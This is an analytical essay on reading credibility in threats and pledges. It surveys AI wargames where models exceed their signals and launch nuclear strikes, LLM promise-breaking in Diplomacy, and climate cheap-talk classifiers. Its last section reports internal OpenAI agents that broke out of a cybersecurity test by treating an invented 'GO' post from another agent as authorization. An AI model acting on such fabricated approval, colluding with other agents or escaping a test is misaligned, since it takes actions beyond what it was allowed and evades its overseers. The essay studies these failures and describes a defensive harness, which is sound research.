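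The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. Conventional actions are about 10 points apart, so Claude could go four steps further than it had announced and still match. Most of the higher nuclear actions are 75 to 150 points apart, so going even one step further counts as a mismatch.

The simulation also made some nuclear-level actions escalate by accident, with a probability of 5% to 15%, and this affected 46 turns. An accident could only make an action more extreme. At least some of the published figures record the action after the accident, so some of Claude's apparent deceptions may have been accidental escalations.

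There is better evidence that GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents. It forecast actions 43 points too low on average, and 11% of its forecasts were too low by at least 200 points. It had written that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them", but in another assessment it attributed this to poor self-control. The reason hardly matters for forecasting, since a rival that often goes too far will do so whether it is cunning or careless. The published averages don't show whether GPT-5.2's forecasts of Claude improved during a game, so it is unclear how far it failed to learn.

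When an action escalated by accident, only the player that took it knew. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and models took their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this a textbook error of attribution. Whether it was an error in a given case depends on the opponent's record, and the same act should cause far more alarm when it comes from a habitual deceiver. Suppose one nuclear action in ten escalates by accident. If a rival deliberately exceeds its signals 60% of the time, the probability that an action that goes too far is deliberate is about 94%. If the rival does so only 5% of the time, the probability is about 34%.

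### A record of restraint meets a deadline

In one game, Gemini trusted GPT-5.2's record just as that record stopped predicting what GPT-5.2 would do. Each side was told that defeat would destroy its government, and the game was limited to 20 turns. Near the end, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory.

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same |
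| 18 | A nuclear threat against the opponent's forces (350) | A major conventional assault (80) |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | Chose the same, and an accident turned it into strategic nuclear war (1,000) |

Before turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's actions usually fell short of its statements. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's nuclear superiority, and forecast that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort, which scores 100. GPT-5.2 then launched a strike that destroyed Gemini.

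To see what was wrong with that forecast, suppose GPT-5.2 counts using nuclear weapons as equal to a 30-percentage-point drop in its chance of winning. A strike gives it a 50% chance of winning, so striking is worth 20 points after subtracting the 30. Early in the game, it has a 40% chance of recovering to win without a strike, so it waits. On the last turn or two, that chance falls to 5%, so it strikes.

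A player that would never strike would have behaved exactly as GPT-5.2 did until the end. Eighteen turns of restraint are equally likely from either kind of player, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Gemini could not use the record to tell which kind it faced. It should have relied on how common each kind is and on what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by waiting.

Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, though he leaves open whether it meant to. Little in its published reasoning suggests a plan to deceive. Its signal on turn 19 was accurate, but Gemini could not see it in time. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on territory, the only measure that counted, and that it expected an expanded nuclear attack from Gemini. Those reasons are enough to explain the strike.

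Models made similar forecasting errors in other deadline games. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but forecast only another threat. Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. It took an earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and under the scoring rules that threat alone won the game.

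Models can reason correctly about a known ending when the rules draw attention to it. In one version of Chupilkin's security dilemma, where each side chose whether to attack, the players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. All 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Claude Sonnet went to war in every one of its games, though it never did in the two-player version with an unknown ending. Many players worked backwards from period ten and concluded that they should attack at once. In the crisis simulation, models had to apply the same logic to an opponent whose quiet record suggested continued restraint.

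GPT-5.2's restraint depended on more than the number of turns left. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models choose the final move for a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs in every scenario and language, even when its country was about to win without launching. The prompt included statements that the country's leaders expected a win and that launching would secure one.

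In the same study, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. A rival government can't see which language the other side's adviser is reasoning in. *When Agents Lie* (2026) similarly found that every model it tested broke nearly all its commitments in some games and hardly any in others. A model's record is therefore good evidence only of how it will act in similar situations.

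### How often did opponents back down?

Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. The lowest level counted was an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", and most of the actions involved no nuclear strike. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) nevertheless gave 25% as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons.

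Payne's table shows 4 retreats in 28 cases (14%) for actions that scored 450 or more, but his text gives 18%, which would be 5 in 28. Even this group includes threats as well as deeds, because the ladder scores a threat to destroy cities (850) higher than an actual tactical strike (450).

Opponents de-escalated after 77 of the 285 conditional threats (27%), about the same rate as after nuclear-level actions in general. If opponents had discounted threats from players who didn't follow through, Claude's threats should have worked better than GPT-5.2's. But opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, even though they wrote that GPT-5.2's were hollow. Claude made only 34 conditional threats, so its rate is a rough estimate.

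Payne also reports that the few successes came from players who had already shown that they would act. He gives no count, and GPT-5.2's results fit this claim poorly. Its actions at 450 or above led to retreats in 2 of 7 cases, compared with 1 in 12 for Claude and 1 in 9 for Gemini. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 did better because its escalation came as a surprise after so much restraint. Two retreats are too few to support either explanation.

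None of these rates measures how far opponents believed a threat. There is no figure for how often players de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so 27% could be higher or lower than that baseline. The count also treats a threat as a failure if the opponent stays at the same level, even though a threat of war over any further advance has worked if the rival stays where it is.

The scoring also gives players a strong reason not to retreat. Territory moves towards whichever side takes the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. If one side acts at 450, its opponent loses territory by answering at 80 but not by matching it. A player that fully believes a nuclear threat may therefore match it. This may help explain why no model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, though Payne offers other explanations, including the models' training.

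Forecasts would be a better measure of belief. If models judge by deeds, they should raise their forecasts of a rival more after a threat if the rival has carried out earlier threats than after the same threat if it has not. Payne recorded a forecast from each side on every turn and published the results, so a researcher could check this without running another game.

### Does mutual credibility speed up escalation?

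Fearon warned that two sides can end up at war if they commit themselves too early. Payne claims support for a related idea, that both sides escalate faster when each believes the other's threats. His evidence is the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Players | Mutual credibility | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
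| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility escalated first. Of the two pairs with high credibility, one finished quickly and the other lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, the lowest nuclear level. The table can't support the conclusion that distrust speeds up escalation, even if the results lean that way, because each row is a single game, only Gemini's game had a deadline, and Claude and GPT-5.2 played different scenarios.

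A single game is especially weak evidence when models are inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* asked eight models each question five times, with the options in random order. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. A second game between two copies of Claude might have gone quite differently.

How credible Claude and GPT-5.2 were probably explains less than what they were credible about. Players who expect each other to attack have a reason to strike first, but they can wait if they expect each other to wait. Testing the effect of credibility itself would require keeping the players and the scenario the same and changing only the record that each side sees.

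### Which promises hold in Diplomacy?

Diplomacy players have to judge promises of help as well as threats. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that long-term trust can be critical to success because private agreements aren't binding.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether the model kept them in its next set of orders. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

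| Model | Broke promises not to interfere | Broke defensive promises | Broke promises of a joint attack | Broke promises to support another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Whether a promise was kept depended more on the kind of promise than on which model made it. All four models kept most of their promises to stay neutral and broke most of their promises to help. A receiver that learned only each model's overall record would trust promises of neutrality too little and promises of help too much.

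Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom most. Incompetence may explain some of the broken promises. A player can keep out of someone's way by doing nothing, but supporting another player's unit takes a correctly written order that fits the other player's move. In the researchers' main benchmark, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. Such a mistake still harms an ally who needed the support as much as a betrayal would. The judge, GPT-4o, counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and its verdicts agreed only moderately when the researchers varied its settings.

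The promise tracking doesn't show whether the other players believed any of this. A separate experiment by Duffy and colleagues comes closer. They set up a position in which every other country, each played by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of messages to win them over. No moves took place in between, so only the messages could change their minds.

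Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness and empathy. An apology without a change in behaviour is cheap talk, so a model that forgives Turkey after hearing one is judging by words. But lies worked only about 11% of the time, so even this small model usually kept its earlier view.

### When talk and conduct agree

Chupilkin's security dilemma shows how hard it is to separate the effects of words and deeds. Any attack ended the game, so a player that reached the second period knew its opponent had not attacked in the first. In the version with messages, the player could also read what the opponent had said.

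After one peaceful period, players almost never attacked. War broke out later in 1 of the 29 surviving games without messages and in 1 of the 47 with them. The first period of peace may have been enough to convince players, so that messages added little. Models still filled their messages with remarks about trust and records of "perfect cooperation".

In the version with messages, one player attacked while the other held back in 27 of the 34 wars. Trust in a false promise can't explain most of these one-sided attacks, because nearly all the wars began before anyone could read a message. The 80 games without messages had almost as many one-sided attacks (25) but more mutual attacks (27, compared with 7 in the version with messages).

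In one proposal, GPT-5 suggested that a player who wanted to stop cooperating should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period ahead, which would have made talk easier to check. But agreeing to this rule is also cheap talk, so a player planning a surprise attack would agree to it too. A better test would pair such a player with opponents who have kept or broken the same rule in earlier games, and ask how likely each opponent is to attack.

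### What an adviser on crises would need to show

These games lack several things that make real threats credible. Payne's alliance scenario gives both sides the same warning that allies are watching and will lose faith in a leader who backs down, but the scoring imposes no penalty for going back on a threat. No voters or parliament can remove the leader. The games therefore did not test whether the models would be more likely to believe a leader who had staked more on a threat.

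The simulation also doesn't assign each signal its own cost. In reality, moving nuclear weapons forward costs money and creates risks, while announcing that their use is under consideration costs almost nothing. In the simulation, both are steps on the ladder, and either can win territory against a milder opponent. So if a model reacted more strongly to the deployment, we can't tell whether it was responding to the deployment's cost, its danger or its effect on the score.

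Testing a matched group of people would show whether the models' mistakes are unusual. The three models' trust in a quiet record might be no worse than a human team's. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of bargaining over Greenland, also lacks a human comparison and calls for students or experts to play with the same roles and options. The human players should work in groups, since governments make decisions that way. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wayne and colleagues in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, then revised their judgments less after receiving new information.

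So far, the results come from older models in artificial games. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players, and they say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows the source of the escalation. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit.

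Models also make mixed judgments when they analyse real events. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models following a conflict involving Iran rated nuclear threats as much more likely than a nuclear detonation, sensibly distinguishing coercion from use. But some thought the fighting would probably make Iran abandon its non-proliferation commitments at once, and so overestimated the chance of a formal withdrawal.

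A government that wants a model's advice on a rival's threat could first test whether the model makes Gemini's mistake. The test describes a rival that has made several threats over 18 turns and carried out none. In one version many turns remain, and in the other the rival will lose everything next turn unless it strikes. Both versions state that 30% of such rivals would strike when facing that deadline and that none would strike earlier. The correct forecast is 0% for the first version and 30% for the second. A model that answers 0% to both gives the record too much weight, and one that answers 30% to both fails to account for the deadline.

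## Can models tell binding pledges from posturing in official and company statements?

A company that publishes a climate pledge seldom says what it would lose by breaking it, whereas the rules of a game set out what each player stands to lose. An analyst therefore has to work out the company's potential losses from a long document written for other purposes. Researchers have trained language models to help by separating firm pledges from vague ones.

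### Measuring cheap talk in climate reports

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) built a Cheap Talk Index from 14,584 annual reports by large listed companies. The index relies on ClimateBERT, a small language model that labels text rather than writing it. They had trained the model on about two million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports.

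One classifier picks out the paragraphs that contain a climate commitment. Another labels each of them specific or non-specific, depending on whether it gives clear and tangible details about the company. The index is the vague share:

Cheap Talk Index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments

The index doesn't account for how many commitments a company makes. A company with 30 vague commitments out of 40 scores 0.75, the same as a company with three out of four. The first company could lower its score to 0.60 by adding ten precise but trivial commitments, such as changing the light bulbs in ten named offices.

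"Commitment" is also broader here than in ordinary speech, because it covers past actions as well as future targets. A company that has closed a coal plant but describes the closure vaguely will raise its cheap-talk score, even though closing a plant is expensive.

### How good are the labels?

*Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies of software for spotting misleading environmental claims. Classifiers that look for commitments, actions or emission targets mostly score above 80% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Bingler and colleagues' specificity classifier scored 77%, close to the scores of much simpler methods.

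The people who labelled the examples also had trouble judging specificity. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. At 0.17, annotators disagree 83% as often as they would by chance, so if half the passages were specific, two annotators would disagree on about 41% of them. Calamai and colleagues suggest that the task itself may not be well defined.

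Labelling errors also make companies look more alike than they are. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of vague commitments and 80% of specific ones. If 30 of a company's 40 commitments are vague, the classifier will label about 65% of them vague instead of 75%. If only 10 of the 40 are vague, it will label about 35% vague instead of 25%. The gap between the two companies shrinks from 50 percentage points to 30. An average over thousands of reports can still be useful despite these errors, but a comparison of two similar companies may be unreliable.

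Larger models have the same uneven record. *ML-Promise* (Seki, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,010 passages in five languages from companies' environmental, social and governance reports. GPT-4o answered four questions about each test passage, with six similar labelled passages as examples. *SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the same four questions, with a different selection of passages.

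| Question about an English passage | GPT-4o's F1 score | Best score in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a promise? | 0.866 | 0.823 |
| Does it give evidence of action? | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| How clearly does the evidence support the promise? | 0.467 | 0.669 |
| When could a reader check the promise? | 0.693 | 0.577 |

About 85% of the English test passages contained a promise, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right that often. This makes the score for finding promises less impressive. The score for clarity is unstable, since the same GPT-4o system scored 0.639 instead of 0.467 when the organisers entered it in the contest as a baseline.

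Clarity comes closest to what an analyst wants to know, but all the evidence comes from the company's own report. Annotators called the evidence misleading in only 4 of 105 English cases, too few to show whether a model can recognise misleading evidence. *ESGPT* (2026) covers more features of a pledge, including its specificity, timeline, progress and verifiability, but not what the company would lose by breaking it.

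Nobody has yet assembled a dataset of verified greenwashing, according to Calamai and colleagues. These scores therefore measure how well a model reproduces people's labels for certain features of the text, and researchers have yet to show that those features correlate with broken promises.

### A precise pledge can still be free to break

Suppose a lender offers cement companies a loan that would save each of them €5 million, but only if they make a climate pledge. Of these companies, 30% intend to cut their emissions anyway. For the others, cutting emissions would cost far more than any penalty in the table. Each row is a separate case in which the lender asks for a different pledge.

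| Pledge | Does the index count it as cheap talk? | What a company loses by breaking it | Belief that a company making it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We aim to lead the way in low-carbon cement" | Yes | Nothing | 0.30 |
| "We will cut emissions per tonne by 30% by 2030" | No | Nothing | 0.30 |
| The same, with extra interest if it misses the target | No | €1 million | 0.30 |
| The same, with more extra interest | No | €8 million | 1 |

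An insincere company will make any of the first three pledges, because each leaves it at least €4 million better off. Only the €8 million penalty deters it. A correct reading therefore separates the bottom row from the rest, but the index separates the top row instead.

Precise wording is useful because a vague pledge or threat makes it hard to show that someone failed to follow through. But a penalty also requires someone willing to impose it.

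The index may also miss other differences between costly and cheap signals. Bingler and colleagues expected companies to write less vaguely if they had announced a target that an outside body, the Science Based Targets initiative, would verify, but found no such difference. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary reporting framework, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, scored the same or higher on cheap talk. Companies that investors were pressing through the Climate Action 100+ campaign scored about 4 to 6 percentage points lower. Investors can sell their shares or vote against the board, and their pressure may well have improved what companies wrote. But the campaign chose which companies to press, and those may have differed from the others to begin with.

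### Does talk predict what companies do?

If vague pledges are cheap talk, the companies that make them should do less about their emissions. Bingler and colleagues' slides conclude that "cheap talkers increase emissions more", but their results support this only for 2017 to 2020. Over the full period, 2010 to 2020, emissions grew no faster at companies with a higher cheap-talk index. From 2017 to 2020, they grew faster at those companies when the total included emissions by suppliers and customers. For emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it bought, the link appeared in only one of two versions of the analysis.

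Companies with more negative environmental coverage also wrote more vaguely, and those that wrote more vaguely later received more negative coverage, although this second link was weak outside 2017 to 2020.

*Measuring climate credibility?* (Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri, 2026) looks at earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors and take questions, instead of annual reports. It covers up to 2,707 listed companies from 2010 to 2021 and uses the share of two-word phrases in each company's calls that are about climate. This measure comes from a dictionary of phrases, not a language model, and it counts mentions of climate whether or not anyone promises anything.

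When managers talked more about climate in their prepared remarks, their company tended to appear in more news reports of greenwashing the next year. Climate talk in their answers to questions had no such link. But the amount of climate talk in prepared remarks was not associated with changes in emissions over the next one, two or three years.

The link with greenwashing reports is fragile. For the number of reports, it is only just statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The chance of having any report rose by 0.75 percentage points, but that result is not significant after the correction. Chortareas and colleagues also raise an innocent explanation, which is that companies more exposed to climate issues may both talk about them more and attract more journalists.

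Emissions are also an imperfect record of conduct. A company can lower its total by selling a dirty factory that keeps polluting under a new owner, and its total can rise as it grows even if each product gets cleaner. In almost a quarter of the company-years in the data, total emissions were identical to the year before, which suggests that some figures were carried forward.

The two studies are compatible because one measures how vague a company's pledges are and the other measures how much it talks. Bingler and colleagues also mostly compare companies with others in the same country and sector, while Chortareas and colleagues compare each company with itself in other years. That choice can change a result a great deal. In another part of the 2026 study, a link between bank borrowing and an index of emissions growth relative to talk shrank by about four fifths once each company was compared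 with itself.

Companies may also write so much alike that their wording tells an analyst little, which is known as pooling. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) applied Bingler and colleagues' classifiers to reports from 828 American companies. Larger emitters disclosed more commitments and actions but did not consistently include numerical targets with them, and styles were similar across sectors and company sizes. These results are consistent with pooling, but the finding about targets needs checking because the paper's description of its labelling rule appears to swap "net zero" and "reduction".

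### Ministers and central banks

Government promises are easier to test because laws are public. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had Llama 3.3 extract promises from Greek ministers' speeches, check each one against the relevant law, and label it fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. Across three laws, on labour protection, public contracts and civil protection, the most common label was deferred, meaning the law left the matter to a later ministerial decision.

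Deferral is worth extracting because a minister who can settle the details later can still back out. But the speeches date from 2025 and the laws from 2016 to 2021, so the ministers were largely talking about existing laws. The exercise therefore tests whether a model can match a speech to a statute, not whether it can tell which promises a government will keep. Experts have not yet checked the model's labels.

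Central banks tell markets where interest rates are likely to go, which economists call forward guidance. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, states the bank's intentions explicitly. *Economic Policy Taxonomy* (2025) calls Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, a "less-binding" version that may leave out the details of future decisions.

*Reading Copom's Tone* (2026) describes a model that scores statements by the committee that sets Brazil's interest rates:

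guidance score = direction × explicitness

Direction is +1 for higher rates, −1 for lower rates and 0 if the next move is unclear. Explicitness is 1 for a plain statement, 0.5 for a hint or a conditional statement and 0 for no guidance. A plain statement that rates will rise therefore scores +1, and "rates may rise if inflation persists" scores +0.5.

Halving the score of a conditional statement makes sense, since the bank can drop the plan without breaking its word. But explicitness has the same weakness as specificity in climate reports. Two banks could announce a rise in identical words even if one has a reputation to protect and the other has broken its guidance several times.

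In *Ornithologist* (2025), a language model follows human-written decision trees to classify statements from Australia's central bank. Its scores carry information about future interest rates, so the bank's statements are related to what it later does. A central bank usually wants markets to understand its plans, and in the Crawford-Sobel game cheap talk is informative when the two sides' interests are close. A model can therefore predict rates from such statements without knowing which of them bind the bank.

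### Finding a promise and predicting whether it will be kept

*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) tested how well models recognise promises in chat from laboratory games. In one game, a player sent a message to a partner, who then decided whether to trust the player. If the partner did, the player chose whether to return the favour. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat each read the messages five times, and the most common answer counted.

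The models agreed with a new team of human coders (Cohen's kappa of 0.865) slightly better than that team agreed with the original coding (0.800). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With either set of labels, players who had made a promise were more often trusted by their partners and more often returned the favour. These promises were informative even though they cost nothing to make, as many were in the experiments with threats.

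But the models only had to say whether a message contained a promise, not whether the player would keep it. "I'll definitely share" is a promise whether or not the writer means it, so a model could label every message correctly and still be unable to tell which players to trust. To test whether it can, a researcher could give it the message and the payoffs, ask how likely the player is to return the favour, and compare its answers with what the players did.

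Agreement with human coders can also overstate accuracy. Baranski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated coder who is right 90% of the time and a model that matches the coder 82% of the time. If the model learns only from the coder, it is right 75.6% of the time. The problem is worse for the climate classifiers, because their annotators barely agreed on what "specific" meant.

The study also found that models often misunderstood shorthand that human coders understood. In a three-player bargaining game, players wrote things like "50-50 me you?" to propose that the two of them split the money and leave the third player out. When the researchers explained the shorthand in the prompt, agreement with the human coders on that category rose from 0.46 to 0.76. Diplomats and central bankers also use shorthand, so an analyst who gives a model a foreign ministry's statements should also explain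 what the ministry's stock phrases have meant before and what it did after using them.

### Reading AI companies' release decisions

Companies' actions also reveal their intentions, but they can be as hard to interpret as their pledges. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. One of its case studies, on the release of large language models, discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product.

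When a company delays releasing a model, an analyst can ask how much money it spent or passed up, which options it gave up, and what it would lose by reversing course. By waiting, Anthropic gave up revenue and the chance to be first, which it could not get back. But the delay created no penalty for releasing the next model sooner, so it was better evidence of what the company valued then than of what it would do later.

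The delay is also weaker evidence of caution when other explanations are plausible. A company whose product is not ready loses little by waiting, and can describe the wait as caution. The analyst therefore needs evidence that the company could have released the model and expected to profit from it.

In more recent cases, it is unclear who made the decision. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the US government, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the Trump administration. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and a restricted version of another model, Mythos.

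Suppose 30% of AI companies would put safety ahead of profit. If 60% of those companies would voluntarily restrict a powerful model, and only 10% of the others would, then a voluntary restriction raises the probability that a company puts safety first from 0.30 to 0.72. If the government pressures every company and 95% of both groups comply, the same restriction leaves the probability at 0.30. A restriction also becomes less informative as it becomes routine, and it no longer distinguishes a company once nearly all of them do it. The TIME article *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes how leading companies increasingly limit access to their most capable models.

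CSET also points out that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official may see a delay as a sacrifice when the company considers it an ordinary business decision, and a model trained mostly on official commentary could make the same mistake.

### What to ask a model to extract

An analyst who asks "Is this pledge credible?" is likely to get an answer based on tone and detail. It is safer to ask for the facts that determine what a bluffer would do. For the imaginary cement company, a useful extraction might look like this:

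| What to extract | Example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise and its deadline | Cut emissions per tonne by 30% by 2030 | Precise enough to check |
| What would count as breaking it | An audited figure that misses the target | Someone other than the company will know |
| What the company gains by being believed | A loan that saves it €5 million | Any penalty has to be larger than this |
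| Money already spent | €40 million on a new kiln that also saves fuel | Weak evidence, because an insincere company might buy it too |
| Options given up | None, since it has kept its coal contracts | It can still change its mind cheaply |
| Penalty for retreat, and who imposes it | €1 million in extra interest, charged by the lender | Too small to deter a bluff |
| Ways out | It may recalculate the target after a merger | The real penalty could be zero |
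| Whether it had a choice | The law does not require a target | The pledge could have been informative |

The model should quote the passage behind each answer and write "not stated" where there is none. It also needs more than the company's report, because the penalty may be in a loan agreement, a way out of the pledge in a footnote to the accounts, and the legal requirement in a statute. The same questions work for a foreign ministry's threat if troops moved replace money spent and the leader's public standing replaces the interest rate.

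The analyst should ask how likely the company is to keep its word only after that. As in the Orrin Freight test, the estimate should rise if the penalty in the documents is changed from €1 million to €8 million, but not if the wording is made warmer. If a model fails that test, the analyst can still use it to find the facts but should work out the probability separately.

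## Do models act on their doubts about bad advice?

An analyst who distrusts a model's estimate can work out the probability separately. There is often no such check when the model works as an agent, browsing websites, buying goods or changing software for a user. If the agent reads bad advice, its doubts protect the user only if they change what it does.

*Under the Influence* describes a real case from July 2026, when internal OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test. One agent reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, with a six-minute deadline it had made up. The first agent took this as authorization and ran the code. The message was cheap talk, since any agent with access to the board could easily have posted it.

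### Three tasks and an adviser with a secret goal

To study such failures under controlled conditions, the researchers gave six models three kinds of task:

- **Web navigation:** the agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game demo without picking up a virus (4 tasks).
- **Online purchases:** the agent picks the best of four real listings for similar items, one of which is a scam (10 tasks).
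- **Code changes:** the agent picks one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one safely repairs a security flaw (10 tasks).

The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Before each decision, GPT-5 wrote them a sentence or two of advice. GPT-5 had the right answer and secret instructions to steer the models either towards it or away from it. The models were told only that the advice came from another player. In one purchase, the harmful adviser praised a 1969 Camaro convertible for costing half as much as the others, while the helpful adviser warned that the same car was suspiciously cheap.

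Without advice, the models succeeded 71.2% of the time. Harmful advice lowered this by 40.6 percentage points to 30.6%, a relative drop of 57%. Helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points to 91.1%, a relative gain of 28%.

With only 24 tasks, individual models' scores are rough. Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to 0% in web navigation is a difference of three tasks. The averages also give the four web tasks as much weight as the ten purchases. Weighting all 24 tasks equally gives a fall of 38 points and a rise of 24, so the overall pattern holds.

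These figures don't show that models believe bad advice more readily than good. Success could have fallen by 71 points but risen by only 29, and helpful advice achieved more of its possible effect (69%) than harmful advice did (57%). *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) did find that wrong answers from peers swayed four small open models more than right ones. When six simulated peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 63% of their correct answers, up from 16% when the peers were split. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 52% of their mistakes, up from 33%. However, the peers gave no reasons, and the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder.

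Success without advice did not predict resistance to bad advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task type, the correlation between success without advice and success under harmful advice was 0.28, which could easily be chance. With so little data, the test could also have missed a real link.

### Three ways to fall for bad advice

An agent that buys the cheap Camaro may not have considered that the adviser might want it to choose badly. It may have thought about the advice and wrongly concluded that the car was a bargain. Or it may have recognised a bad deal and bought the car anyway.

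To find out which, the researchers asked the models to rate each advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Harmful advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice +0.54, and every model rated helpful advice higher. The researchers conclude that the models can judge advice but trust the adviser too naively to use that judgment.

That conclusion fits the purchases and code changes better than web navigation, where the models gave even the right links an average value of only 0.05. The averages also don't show how often a model followed a recommendation it had rated as bad. And the models may have made these estimates without seeing the adviser's arguments, in which case the arguments could have changed their judgment when they chose.

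The agents also had to reply with just a letter or number, which may have made the gap look larger. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested how small models respond when a user questions their answers without giving a reason. Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its mistakes when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), and 43% when the limit was 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8% to 14%. The agents might likewise have used their judgment more if they had written it out first. But Lee's largest model had 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

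Other research supports the idea that a model can identify the right action and still take a wrong one, which some researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this gap by asking a model, as an observer, which action is right and then making it the agent in the same situation.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open models. These models sometimes judged correctly that a policy forbade an action but still preferred that action when choosing what to do. The researchers could still detect the relevant safety information in the models' internal activity at the moment of choice. Altering that activity strongly pushed the models' stated judgment towards "block", but it shifted the preferred action only 1% to 4% as much as an alteration aimed at the action itself. The experiment shows that a model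 can fail to use its judgment, but it had no adviser, so it doesn't show that this is why the agents followed GPT-5.

Agents can also accept a tool's false information over their own correct answers. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents adopted corrupted search results 56% of the time on questions they answered correctly without the tool.

### Making the judgment count

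The remedy in *Under the Influence* is a "vigilance harness", a program that runs around the model and makes the final choice. It asks the model three questions in separate conversations:

1. Which action is the adviser recommending?
2. How good is that action, from −1 to 1? The model doesn't see the advice itself.
3. What would the model do without any advice?

The harness keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. It takes (1 + value) ÷ 2 as the likelihood that a helpful adviser would recommend this action, and the rest as the likelihood that a harmful one would. Bayes' rule then gives a new probability that the adviser is helpful, and the trust score moves part of the way towards it:

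new trust = old trust + 0.5 × size of the value × (Bayesian result − old trust)

If the adviser and the model favour different actions, the harness follows the adviser only when trust in the adviser exceeds an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

Suppose a model that succeeds 70% of the time assigns a value of −0.6 to buying the cheap Camaro. Bayes' rule gives 0.2, trust falls to 0.41, and the harness keeps the model's own choice. If the adviser instead recommends a car that the model values at 0.8, Bayes' rule gives 0.9, but trust rises only to 0.66, so the harness rejects the advice despite its high value. The harness accepts an adviser's first recommendation only if the model values it at about 0.9 or more.

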